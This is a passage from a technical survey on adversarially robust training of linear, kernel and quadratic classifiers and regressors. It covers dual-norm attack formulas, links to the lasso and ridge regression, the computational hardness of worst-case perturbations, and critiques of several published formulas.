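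They tested the robust classifier on pairs of handwritten digits, training on only 50 images of each digit and then deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels. It lost less accuracy than a support vector machine as the number of deleted pixels grew. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, it did better even with nothing deleted. These tests deleted features at random, so they don't measure performance against worst-case deletions. When 50 pixels were deleted, the error in telling 4 from 7 was lowest with K set to about 25 rather than 50, as one would expect if random deletions do less harm than chosen ones.

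*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* addresses the same kind of noise with a linear-programming approximation and with a modified perceptron, which updates the weights one example at a time.

The best weights against an attacker who deletes features can differ from the best weights against one who makes small changes to them. Suppose x = (1, 0.9) and y = 1, and compare w = (2, 0) with w = (1, 1). Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1, their worst-case margins are 1.8 and 1.7, so it is better to put all the weight on the stronger feature. If the attacker can instead delete one feature, the worst-case margins are 0 and 0.9, so it is better to spread the weight across both.

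Even for a linear model, the worst case is hard to compute over some discrete sets. For instance, if certain pairs of words cannot occur in the same message, choosing the compatible words with the greatest total weight is the maximum-weight independent set problem, which is NP-hard. The attack can also become hard to compute if all examples share a budget, for instance if the attacker must delete the same features from every example.

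### Robust losses and penalties

Long before anyone trained against attacks, statisticians added penalties on large weights to keep a model from fitting noise. *Ridge regression* minimises the mean squared residual plus λ‖w‖₂², and the *lasso* uses λ‖w‖₁ instead, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The robust squared loss resembles both. Write rᵢ for the residual of example i. Expanding the square and averaging over the examples gives

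mean of rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖* × (mean of |rᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖*².

For an ℓ∞ attack the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, so the middle term looks like a lasso penalty with λ = 2ε × (mean of |rᵢ|). Unlike the lasso's λ, this coefficient changes with the fit, but Ribeiro and colleagues identify a case in which it is constant. If every y is positive, every feature averages to zero and the weights are small enough, all the residuals are positive and their mean equals the mean of y. Every robust solution is then also a lasso solution for some λ. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods produce almost indistinguishable paths of weights as ε and λ vary.

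For an ℓ2 attack, robust training differs from ridge regression in how it shrinks the weights. Ridge regression moves them towards zero, but they never all reach it unless the features and outputs are completely uncorrelated. Robust training sets all of them to exactly zero once ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X has the examples as its rows, y is the vector of outputs and the norm in the numerator is the attacker's. This happens because the middle term contains the norm of the weights rather than its square, and a norm has a kink at zero.

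In classification, the norm appears inside the loss. The robust hinge loss is at most the penalised loss, which is the ordinary hinge loss plus ε‖w‖*, and it can be much smaller. In the numerical example under ℓ∞, the robust loss is 0 and the penalised loss is 0.7. The penalty grows with ‖w‖* even on examples that no attack of size at most ε can bring below a margin of 1. Attacks on the data distribution, discussed later, lead to a similar penalty outside the loss.

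### When robust training fits the data exactly

If there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training data with no error at all. The one with the smallest dual norm is the *minimum-norm interpolator*. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, when the examples are linearly independent, it minimises the robust squared loss if and only if 0 < ε ≤ ε̄, where

ε̄ = 1/(n × maxᵢ |αᵢ|)

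and α is the vector that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, again in the attacker's norm.

The threshold comes from a trade-off between fitting the examples exactly and reducing the norm. By linear duality, |αᵢ| measures how fast the interpolator's norm can fall as the residual on example i grows from zero. To first order, a small residual r on that example raises the robust loss by 2ε‖w‖*r/n, while the smaller norm reduces it by 2ε²‖w‖*|αᵢ|r. The residual therefore doesn't lower the loss as long as ε|αᵢ| ≤ 1/n, and if this holds for every example, exact fitting is optimal.

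A single training example shows how abrupt the change is. Let y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1, and consider weights of the form w = ax under an ℓ2 attack. The robust loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². It is minimized at a = 1, a perfect fit, when ε is between 0 and 1, and at a = 0 when ε is above 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which decreases smoothly as λ grows and fits perfectly only at λ = 0. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same pattern on synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 features. The robust model's training error dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted radius, while the errors of ridge and lasso approached zero gradually.

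Every radius up to ε̄ produces the same model, the minimum-norm interpolator, which also fits any noise in the labels. A learner who cautiously chooses a small radius may therefore gain nothing from it.

The result can also be read more favorably, as showing that the interpolator is already robust to attacks of radius ε̄ on the training data. The paper extends this to new data by bounding the gap between the root-mean-square errors with and without an attack of radius ε′. The bound uses ε̄, but for an interpolator ε̄ cancels and leaves ε′‖w‖*, which bounds the gap for any linear model. The interpolator is therefore robust on new data because its dual norm is small. That robustness can disappear if the attacker uses a different norm. For a minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator under ℓ∞ attacks, the paper's bound grows with √d.

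### Choosing the radius

Sometimes the threat determines ε. A learner who only wants accurate predictions on ordinary data must choose it another way, and the changing coefficient helps. The right λ for the lasso is proportional to the size of the noise, which the learner usually doesn't know. In robust training, noisier data produce larger residuals, which automatically strengthen the middle term. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for ℓ∞ training that holds for any radius above 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, where e is the noise vector. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so this threshold stays the same. With Gaussian noise and enough data, the threshold is above ε̄, so the learner does not interpolate.

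Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, use the result to set a default value. They draw random Gaussian vectors in place of e, compute the ratio without the factor of 3, and take its 95th percentile. They compare ℓ∞ training at this default with a lasso whose λ is tuned by cross-validation, which tests each value on held-out parts of the data. The scores below are R², the share of variance that the model explains. Always predicting the mean scores 0, and a model that does worse has a negative score.

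| Data set | Robust, no attack | Lasso, no attack | Robust, attack of radius 0.2 | Lasso, attack of radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Pollution | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Diamonds | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The robust model scored higher under attack on all seven data sets in the comparison, though on some by only a few hundredths. Without an attack, it matched the lasso or scored slightly lower.

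### Solvers that use the formula

Once the formula has removed the inner maximum, a general convex solver can train the model. Subgradient steps also work, but their error shrinks only like 1/√T over T rounds. Ribeiro and colleagues developed faster methods by rewriting the problem differently for classification and regression.

For classification with the logistic loss, they introduce one extra variable t, which stands in for the norm:

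minimise the mean of log(1 + e^(−mᵢ + ρt)) subject to ρt ≥ ε‖w‖*,

where ρ > 0 is a scaling constant. The loss increases with t, so at the optimum ρt equals ε‖w‖* and the problem is the original one. The difference is that the objective is now smooth and the kinks are all in the constraint. The learner can therefore use *projected gradient descent*, which follows each gradient step with a projection onto the constraint set. The projection takes time proportional to d for ℓ2 attacks, and to d log d for ℓ∞ attacks, where it involves sorting the weights. The extra variable thus recovers the faster rates for smooth functions, 1/T or, with acceleration, 1/T².

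Regression uses a different device. For positive numbers a and b,

(a + b)² = the minimum over η between 0 and 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η),

and the minimum is at η = a/(a + b). In the numerical example under ℓ2, a is the absolute residual, 2, and b is ε‖w‖₂ = 0.5. Then η = 0.8, and the sum is 4/0.8 + 0.25/0.2 = 6.25, which is 2.5². With η fixed, the loss is a squared residual plus a squared norm, so the learner only has to solve a ridge regression in which each example has its own weight. The algorithm alternates between solving the ridge regression and updating every η. For ℓ∞ attacks it splits the square further, with one term for each |wⱼ|. The combined problem is convex in w and all the η together, so the alternation converges to the global optimum, given a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. That constant is needed in practice, because robust training often produces residuals or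 weights that are exactly zero.

Ridge regression with n examples and d features takes on the order of d²n + d³ or n²d + n³ steps, whichever is smaller. The second count is much smaller in genetics, where features far outnumber examples. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of 504 wheat lines from 55,067 genetic markers, for which n²d is about 1.4 × 10^10 and d³ is about 1.7 × 10^14. Their solver finished in less than five minutes, while CVXPY, a widely used package for convex optimisation, had not converged after a day.

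That comparison used CVXPY's default solver. The paper also reports times, in seconds, for CVXPY with the commercial solver MOSEK:

| Parameters | CVXPY, default solver | CVXPY with MOSEK | Specialised solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

The specialised solver was about five times as fast as MOSEK with 1,000 parameters and a little over twice as fast with 30,000. The gain is useful but much smaller than the wheat example suggests. The implementation also needs the whole data set to fit in memory and doesn't use a graphics processor. A version for models with several outputs would need a different attack formula.

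### Kernel models

Like the filter with weights for pairs of words, a *kernel model* is linear in features φ(x) that are non-linear functions of the input. There may be infinitely many features, but the learner doesn't have to compute them, because training needs only their inner products, which a formula called the kernel gives. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

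The robust loss is still convex in the model f, but the attacker now changes x, and the prediction is not linear in x. The dual-norm formula no longer applies, and the attack problem is intractable in general. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, therefore let the attacker change the features directly, by any vector of norm at most ε in the feature space. The model is linear there, so the robust squared loss is

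(|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the norm of f in the same space. The alternating method carries over, with a kernel ridge regression in each round at a cost of order n³.

This is a relaxation of the attack on inputs, because the attacker can also choose feature vectors that correspond to no input. The formula therefore bounds the harm from any input x′ with ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε. For the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance between two feature vectors is 2 − 2k(x, x′), so the bound covers all input changes with

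‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ √((1/γ) log(2/(2 − ε²))).

With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the radius is about 0.071. The paper's list of radii has ε where this calculation has ε², which would give 0.226 and overstate the protection threefold.

The paper tests the method on the abalone data by attacking the inputs. Its scores are again R²:

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack of 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
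| Kernel ridge regression, tuned | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Attacks on inputs, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Attacks on features, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Attacks on features, ε = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Training against the relaxed attack protected the model better than training against attacks on the inputs, even though the test attacks changed inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the relaxed problem is easier to optimise. This is plausible, since training on inputs depends on an attack oracle with no guarantee of accuracy. The test has the same weakness, because an attack that misses the worst input change makes any of these models look more robust than it is. The larger feature radius also lowered the score on clean data from 0.57 to 0.38.

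## Losses and perturbations that tie several quantities together

The dual-norm formula works because the input affects the loss through a single number, the score. But many models have several outputs. A model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature in twenty cities has twenty outputs, and a change to the input that worsens the forecast for one city may improve it for another. The attacker has to find the change that does the most harm overall.

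Suppose a linear model predicts Wx, where the weight matrix W has one row per output and one column per input. Its residuals are r = Wx − y, and changing the input by δ turns them into r + Wδ. The loss is the ℓq norm of this vector, and the attacker can choose any δ with ℓp norm at most ε. The loss is the sum of the absolute errors across outputs when q = 1, the Euclidean distance between prediction and outcome when q = 2, and the largest absolute error when q = ∞. These losses are convex in W, so the robust loss is too, but they are also convex in δ, over which the attacker maximises.

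When r = 0, the worst loss is ε times the *operator norm* ‖W‖p→q, which is the largest ℓq norm that Wδ can have when δ has ℓp norm 1. If the operator norm is NP-hard to compute, the attack problem is too.

### Three easy cases

In *Computation of Matrix Norms with Applications to Robust Optimization*, Steinberg (2005) lists three cases in which the operator norm is easy to compute. All three remain easy when r is not zero.

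If p = 1, the attacker only has to try the 2d corners of the ℓ1 ball, each of which changes one of the d inputs by ε in one direction.

If q = ∞, the loss is the largest absolute residual. The attacker solves one single-output problem for each row of W, and the worst loss is the largest value of |rᵢ| + ε‖wᵢ‖*, where wᵢ is row i. This case mirrors p = 1 because ‖W‖p→q equals the norm of Wᵀ as a map from the dual of ℓq to the dual of ℓp.

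If p = q = 2, the operator norm is the largest singular value of W, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. When r is not zero, the attack becomes the trust region subproblem, and local search can miss the global maximum. For example, let W be diagonal with entries 2 and 1, r = (1, 0), and ε = 1. The squared loss is (1 + 2δ₁)² + δ₂². It has a local maximum of 1 at δ = (−1, 0), but its global maximum is 9, at δ = (1, 0).

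The *S-lemma* makes this problem tractable. Let f and g be quadratic functions, with g positive at some point. Then f ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0 exactly when there is a number μ ≥ 0 such that f − μg ≥ 0 everywhere. Such a μ clearly guarantees that f ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0, but the converse is surprising because neither function has to be convex.

To apply it, let f(δ) = t − ‖r + Wδ‖₂² and g(δ) = ε² − ‖δ‖₂². Then t bounds the squared loss over the whole ball exactly when, for some μ ≥ 0,

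‖r + Wδ‖₂² − μ‖δ‖₂² + με² ≤ t for every δ.

For μ above the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, the left side has a finite maximum over δ, which is

με² + ‖r‖₂² + bᵀ(μI − WᵀW)⁻¹b, with b = Wᵀr.

The smallest valid t is therefore the minimum of a convex function of the single number μ. In the example, this function is μ + 1 + 4/(μ − 4), and its minimum is exactly 9, at μ = 6. The learner can also write the condition on t as a semidefinite constraint with entries linear in t, μ and W, then train by solving a single semidefinite program with one such constraint per example.

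### Where the attack becomes hard

Steinberg proved that computing the operator norm is NP-hard whenever p > q. This case includes the squared loss under ℓ∞ attacks, which are a natural choice when every input has its own measurement error.

Her proof starts from the problem of dividing positive integers a₁, …, aₙ into two groups with equal sums. Let W = I − c·aaᵀ, where c > 0 is very small. When p > q, the vectors with the largest ℓq norm for a given ℓp norm are those whose coordinates all have the same absolute value. Multiplying such a vector by W leaves it unchanged if its signs divide the integers equally, and shortens it otherwise. The operator norm therefore reaches n^(1/q − 1/p) only if an equal division exists, and Steinberg shows that otherwise the norm is smaller by a detectable amount.

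This argument fails when p = q, because multiplying by I then preserves the norm of every vector and so does not favour the sign vectors. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) proves hardness for every rational p = q except 1 and 2. For p > 2, the proof builds a matrix that stretches the 2ⁿ sign vectors equally and every other direction less. It multiplies this matrix by a huge factor and stacks it on top of a matrix with one row per edge of a graph, which computes δᵢ − δⱼ. The upper part forces the attacker to stay close to a sign vector, and the lower part then counts the edges between vertices of opposite sign. Maximising this count is MAX-CUT. Transposing the matrix gives the result for p between 1 and 2.

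The question stayed open longer for p < q. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) proved in *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* that approximating the norm within a constant factor is NP-hard under randomized reductions when p and q are both strictly between 1 and 2, or both strictly between 2 and ∞. Less is known when 2 lies between p and q. The norm from ℓ2 to ℓ4 is NP-hard to compute exactly, but showing that it is hard to approximate within a constant factor requires stronger assumptions, such as the Small-Set Expansion hypothesis cited in *Approximating q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025).

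| Attack norm p and loss norm q | Exact operator norm | Efficient approximation |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, any q | Easy: largest column | Not needed |
| Any p, q = ∞ | Easy: largest row, in the dual norm | Not needed |
| p = q = 2 | Easy: largest singular value | Not needed |
| p = ∞, q = 1 | NP-hard | Within a factor of 1.783 |
| p = ∞, q = 2, or p = 2, q = 1 | NP-hard | Within a factor of 1.254 |
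| Other p ≥ 2 ≥ q | NP-hard | Within a factor of 1.783 |
| p and q both above 2 or both below 2, outside the easy cases | NP-hard | No constant factor |
| p < q with 2 between them or equal to one, outside the easy cases | NP-hard for ℓ2 to ℓ4 | Constant factor unlikely for ℓ2 to ℓq with q ≥ 4 |

These results are about matrices with many rows and many columns. Some of the hard cases become easy if the model has few outputs. For example, the ℓ1 norm of the residuals is the largest value of s·(r + Wδ) over all sign vectors s, so the attacker can solve a single-output problem for each s and take the largest result. Ten outputs require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 formulas, regardless of the attack norm or the number of inputs.

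The signs of the entries in W also affect how hard the worst case is to compute. If W has no negative entries and r = 0, an ℓ∞ attacker does the most damage by raising every input by ε. More generally, *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications* (2026) notes that the norm of a non-negative matrix can be computed exactly whenever p ≥ q.

### What an approximate oracle is worth

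For p = ∞ and q = 1, the attacker maximises the sum of sᵢWᵢⱼδⱼ, where every sᵢ and δⱼ is 1 or −1. As in the triangle example, a semidefinite relaxation replaces the signs with unit vectors, so the products sᵢδⱼ become inner products. Suppose W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Any choice of signs for δ makes one output 2 or −2 and the other 0, so the true norm is 2. In the relaxation, the attacker can make δ₁ and δ₂ perpendicular, then point s₁ along their sum and s₂ along their difference. The sum and difference each have length √2, so the relaxation gives 2√2, or about 2.83.

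The *Grothendieck constant* is the largest possible ratio between the relaxed and true values, over matrices of every size. Its exact value is unknown. Bhattiprolu and colleagues cite a lower bound of about 1.676 and an upper bound just below 1.783, and *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (2026) shows that the first decimal is 7. *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors* gives a smaller factor, π/2 (about 1.571), for every p ≥ 2 ≥ q. That factor cannot be right for this relaxation at p = ∞ and q = 1, because it is below the known lower bound.

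The guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks is just as strong when the residuals r are non-zero. Reversing all the signs at once leaves the norm unchanged, so the attacker can treat r as an extra column of the matrix with its own sign.

A learner can minimise the relaxed value instead of the robust loss. The relaxed value is convex in W because it is a maximum of functions that are affine in W. If it is always at most K times the robust loss, the trained model's robust loss is at most K times the lowest possible. This is because the trained model's robust loss is at most its relaxed loss, which is at most the relaxed loss of the model with the lowest robust loss, which is at most K times that model's robust loss.

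For p = ∞ and q = 2, K is √(π/2), or about 1.25. Steinberg's example is the design of filters and antenna arrays, where each component of the built device differs from the design by a small percentage. She argues that since engineers choose the permitted error only roughly, a 25% change in it makes no practical difference.

Even where no constant factor exists, the bound may be usable at realistic sizes. *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010) rules out any constant factor when p ≥ q > 2, but Steinberg's efficient bound is within a factor of 9.48 for every p and q if the matrix has at most 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns, and the factor is below 2.5 if it has at most 100 of each. *Tight computationally efficient approximation of matrix norms with applications* (2022) extends such bounds to wider families of norms.

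### Losses for several classes

A linear classifier with several classes has a weight vector wⱼ for each class and predicts the class with the highest score wⱼ·x. If the true class is y, the margin over a rival class j is mⱼ = (wᵧ − wⱼ)·x. The multiclass hinge loss is the largest value of max(0, 1 − mⱼ) over the rivals. The attacker can take the two maxima in either order, first choosing the rival and then the best δ against it. The robust loss is therefore the largest value over j of

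max(0, 1 − mⱼ + ε‖wᵧ − wⱼ‖*).

This takes one formula per rival, and the result is convex in the weights. The same calculation certifies predictions exactly, whatever loss was used to train the classifier. No attack can change the prediction if every mⱼ is greater than ε‖wᵧ − wⱼ‖*.

*Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for neural network classifiers, is log(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ)), where mⱼ is the margin over rival class j and the sum is over all rivals. With two classes it is the logistic loss. With more than two, every rival contributes to the loss, so the attacker has to trade off one margin against another. Suppose there is one input, perturbed by δ with |δ| ≤ 1, and the margins over two rivals are 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The loss is highest at δ = 1 or δ = −1, where one margin is 0 and the other is 2, so the worst loss is log(1 + 1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.76.

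A simple upper bound lets the attacker choose a different δ for each rival:

log(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ + ε‖wᵧ − wⱼ‖*)).

In the example this is log 3, or about 1.10. The bound is convex in the weights, so a learner can minimise it. It exceeds the true robust loss by at most log(k − 1) for k classes, because the attacker can always concentrate on the rival with the largest term. The gap is at most 0.69 for three classes and 2.20 for ten, which is rather loose when a good classifier's loss is well below 1.

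Chassein and Goerigk, in *Robust Geometric Programming is co-NP hard*, prove a closely related result, that it is co-NP-hard to check whether a sum of exponentials stays below a limit for all allowed values of the uncertain data. Their proof again uses the problem of dividing integers into equal groups, but their uncertainty set is a box cut by a hyperplane, so the result does not cover norm balls.

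For the ℓ∞ ball, the attack on cross-entropy is NP-hard when the number of classes can grow, by a reduction from MAX-CUT. The reduction sets x = 0 and ε = 1, gives the true class zero weights, and adds two rivals for each edge between i and j, with scores δᵢ − δⱼ and δⱼ − δᵢ. An edge adds e⁰ + e⁰ = 2 to the sum of exponentials if δᵢ = δⱼ, and e² + e^(−2), or about 7.52, if one is 1 and the other is −1. The loss is therefore largest when the signs of δ give a maximum cut. The same reduction shows that the attack is NP-hard for the multiclass hinge loss that sums max(0, 1 − mⱼ) over the rivals, where an uncut edge contributes 2 and a cut edge contributes 3.

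The worst-case ℓ∞ attack can be found in polynomial time when the number of classes k is fixed, though this may be of little practical help. The vectors of k − 1 margins that the attacker can reach form a polytope, and the worst case is at one of its corners. With 784 pixels, the polytope has at most 1,568 corners for three classes but can have about 7 × 10^18 for ten. No published proof appears to settle the exact complexity of ℓ2 attacks on cross-entropy.

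*Conic Geometric Programming* (2013) finds a similar division in robust optimisation with sums of exponentials. It gives exact, efficient reformulations for a flexible family of uncertainty sets and notes that an earlier method that allows coupled uncertainty is inexact.

### Budgets shared across examples

So far each example has had its own budget. The attacker may instead have one budget for the whole data matrix X, whose rows are the examples. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (1997), El Ghaoui and Lebret let the attacker add any matrix Δ whose squared entries sum to at most ρ². For a single-output model with weights w, the worst residual norm is

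‖Xw − y‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂.

The triangle inequality shows that the attacker cannot do better, since ‖Δw‖₂ is at most ρ‖w‖₂. The attacker reaches this value by pointing Δw along the residual vector, which puts the largest perturbations on the examples that the model already fits worst. Minimising the formula is a second-order cone program, and El Ghaoui and Lebret solve it with about as much computation as one singular value decomposition.

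The problem becomes harder when the entries of X cannot vary independently. In a model of a signal over time, for instance, one measurement may appear in several rows, so an error in it changes all of them. If δ lists the measurement errors, the residual vector is r + Mδ, where M depends linearly on w. With a limit on ‖δ‖₂, finding the worst attack is again the trust region subproblem, and El Ghaoui and Lebret train with a semidefinite program. If each measurement instead has its own interval, finding the worst attack is the NP-hard case with p = ∞ and q = 2, and the learner must use the bound that is within 25%.

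Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, give the attacker a separate budget for each feature, so that each column of X can move by an ℓ2 distance of at most c. The attacker aligns every column's change with the residual vector, and the worst residual norm is

‖Xw − y‖₂ + c‖w‖₁.

For w = (3, −4) and c = 0.1 the attack adds 0.7, whereas a single budget of ρ = 0.1 for the whole matrix would add 0.5. The minimisers are lasso solutions. The ordinary lasso squares the residual norm, but this only changes which λ corresponds to which c.

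This view also explains why the lasso sets weights to zero. At the optimum, the weight of feature j can be zero as long as |xⱼ·r|/‖r‖₂ ≤ c, where xⱼ is the feature's column and r is the residual vector. This holds exactly when the attacker could remove all correlation between the feature and the residuals by moving the column within the budget c. The learner therefore ignores a feature whose apparent usefulness could be due entirely to the attack.

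For classification, the same three researchers showed in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009) that a shared budget moves the norm penalty outside the hinge loss. Suppose the attacker can change every example, but the norms of the changes must sum to at most c. Each unit of budget raises the total hinge loss by at most ‖w‖*. If at least one example has a margin of 1 or less, the attacker achieves this rate by spending everything on that example. The robust loss is then exactly

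Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖*.

When no hyperplane separates the classes, every w leaves at least one example with a margin below 1, so robust training is equivalent to training a support vector machine with a norm penalty. When the classes are separable, the penalty can overstate the damage, because the attacker may have to use some of the budget before any margin falls below 1.

The equivalence requires an attacker who can concentrate on one example. An attacker who must delete the same features from every example cannot do this, and the attack problem becomes NP-hard. To see this, let each feature represent a vertex of a graph, and let each edge contribute two examples with opposite labels whose score is twice the difference between the features at its endpoints. The combined hinge loss of the two examples is 3 if the attacker deletes exactly one of these features and 2 otherwise, so maximizing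 the total loss again means solving MAX-CUT.

### Quadratic scores

A *quadratic classifier* has the score xᵀAx + b·x + c. The score is linear in A, b and c, so the hinge loss is still convex in the parameters. For an ℓ2 attack, finding the worst case is again a trust region subproblem, which the S-lemma solves exactly whatever the signs of A's eigenvalues. Robust training is therefore a semidefinite program, but a large one. For 28 × 28 images, each training example adds a constraint on a 785 × 785 matrix.

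For ℓ∞ attacks, the attack problem is NP-hard because the classifier includes the filter with pair weights. The quality of the relaxation depends on the matrix in the quadratic form that the attacker maximises. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the relaxed value is at most π/2 times the true maximum, by a theorem of Nesterov that Steinberg uses. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, explains that no analysis can improve this constant for the relaxation, and that without the eigenvalue condition the gap grows like log n for n variables.

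In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) derive a learning guarantee from this kind of gap. If some quadratic classifier makes no errors under ℓ∞ attacks of radius ε, their algorithm efficiently finds one that withstands attacks of a radius smaller by a factor of order √(log d). The square root appears because a quadratic form grows with the square of the radius, so a factor of log d in the value corresponds to a factor of √(log d) in the radius. The learner accepts a smaller protected radius, rather than a higher error rate, in exchange for efficiency.

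### Checking a catalogue of attack formulas

Maurya and colleagues collect worst-case attacks for ten combinations of model, loss and norm, and say they aim to derive exact solutions. The formulas for single-output regression and classification are exact, but some of the others may not be.

A *Gaussian graphical model* describes which variables, such as the activity levels of genes, depend directly on each other. The learner chooses a matrix Ω with positive eigenvalues, and the part of the loss that the attacker can affect is (x + δ)ᵀΩ(x + δ). This expression is linear in Ω, so the robust loss is convex in Ω.

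For ℓ2 attacks, Maurya and colleagues reduce the problem to one variable μ, as the S-lemma does, and the worst-case value they compute is exact. But their formula for the attack, δ = (μI − Ω)⁻¹Ωx, fails when the best μ equals the largest eigenvalue of Ω, because the inverse does not exist. For example, if Ω is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, x = (0, 1) and ε = 1, the best μ is 4. The formula's second coordinate still gives δ₂ = 1/3, but the attacker must also set δ₁ to about 0.94 or −0.94 so that δ has norm 1.

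For ℓ∞ attacks, they give a semidefinite program and read the attack from the last column of its solution. The program is a relaxation because it doesn't constrain the rank of the matrix. It can't be exact in general unless MAX-CUT can be solved efficiently, since the attack problem is MAX-CUT when x = 0 and Ω is a graph's Laplacian plus a tiny multiple of the identity. For a triangle graph, the program gives an optimal value of about 9 rather than 8. When x = 0, the last column also doesn't enter the objective, so an optimal solution can have zeros there, which would mean an attack that changes nothing.

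The program still gives an upper bound on the true worst case. Once the constant xᵀΩx is added, the quadratic form has no negative eigenvalue, so the relaxed value is at most π/2 times the true worst case. A learner gets a certificate by minimising the relaxed value, but not by training on the extracted δ.

For two-layer neural networks, Maurya and colleagues write the attacker's objective as g(δ) − h(δ), with both functions convex, and apply the difference-of-convex algorithm. In each round, the algorithm replaces h with its tangent at the current point and minimises the resulting convex function. The objective never gets worse, but the algorithm is usually guaranteed only to approach a critical point. Maurya and colleagues claim that it finds the global optimum because such algorithms are "globally convergent". In optimisation, this phrase normally means that a method converges from any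 starting point, not that it reaches the best solution.

The algorithm can get stuck, just as local search does, on the earlier problem of maximising (δ + 0.1)² between −1 and 1. With g = 0 and h = (δ + 0.1)², it moves from −0.5 to −1 in one round and stays there. No efficient method can work for every two-layer network unless MAX-CUT can be solved efficiently. Two hidden units with the activation max(0, z) can compute |δᵢ − δⱼ|, and the sum of these terms over a graph's edges is largest at a maximum cut.

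The catalogue also covers matrix completion, which predicts the missing entries of a table such as users' ratings of films. With the squared loss and a single limit on the sum of squared changes, the worst attack is proportional to the residuals, as in robust least squares. With the hinge loss and a separate limit ε on each entry, the paper's attack is −ε times the predicted value, but it should be −ε times the value's sign. The paper's version exceeds the limit when the predicted value is above 1 in absolute value, and uses only part of it when the value is below 1.

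These problems would not show up in their experiments, which test the models on new data rather than against attacks. They trained the graphical model on the gene activity of breast cancer patients and tested it on that of ovarian cancer patients. The log-likelihood was −7,985 with ordinary training and −3,572 with the ℓ∞ method. The large gain suggests that the method is helpful regularisation, but not that it finds the worst attack.

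### Linked objects

Sometimes a classifier has to label many objects together. For example, linked web pages are more likely to be both spam or both legitimate. An *associative Markov network* gives each possible labelling a score that adds up the evidence from each page's features and a reward for every pair of linked pages with the same label. The network is trained to score the true labelling higher than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the number of labels that differ.

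Torkamani and Lowd, in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, let an attacker change up to D binary features across all the pages. The attack problem is to choose the altered features x and the wrong labelling y together to maximise the wrong labelling's advantage. The score contains products of x and y, which makes the problem non-convex. Torkamani and Lowd replace each product with a new variable z and add linear inequalities that make z equal to the product when x and y are binary. For fixed weights, the attack problem then relaxes to a linear program. They prove that with two classes this program has a solution in which every variable is 0 or 1, so the relaxation is exact.

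The learner can then replace the linear program with its dual, as Globerson and Roweis did for deleted features, and find the best weights by solving one convex quadratic program. Torkamani and Lowd tested the method on random graphs of 100 objects with 30 features each, on political blogs, and on Reuters news articles. They compared it with an ordinary associative network and with the robust support vector machine of Teo and colleagues, which labels each object separately.

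The method avoids the hardness of MAX-CUT because a link raises a labelling's score only when the two pages it joins have the same label. Finding the best labelling then means dividing the pages into groups with as little link weight as possible between them. This is the minimum cut problem, which can be solved efficiently. If links could also raise the score when the labels differ, as between a buyer and a seller in an auction fraud, finding the best labelling could be a MAX-CUT problem even without an attacker. Torkamani and Lowd leave such networks to future work.

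## Classifiers that are convex in the input

A classifier that flags some inputs and lets the rest through divides the input space into two *decision regions*. Their shape depends on how the score varies with the input, so neither region has to be convex even when the loss is convex in θ, as it is for the filter with pair weights.

Some classifiers assign the same class to every input in a convex region. An anomaly detector may accept all network traffic inside a sphere around the average of normal traffic. A linear classifier has two convex regions, one on each side of its hyperplane. This kind of convexity can help the attacker as well as the learner, depending on which region is convex and how the attacker measures cost.

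### Entering and leaving

Suppose an attacker has an input x that the classifier flags and wants the lowest-cost change that gets it through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the cost of that change the *minimal adversarial cost*. If the cost is the norm of the change, this is also the largest radius that a learner could certify around x. For a known linear model, it is then the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights.

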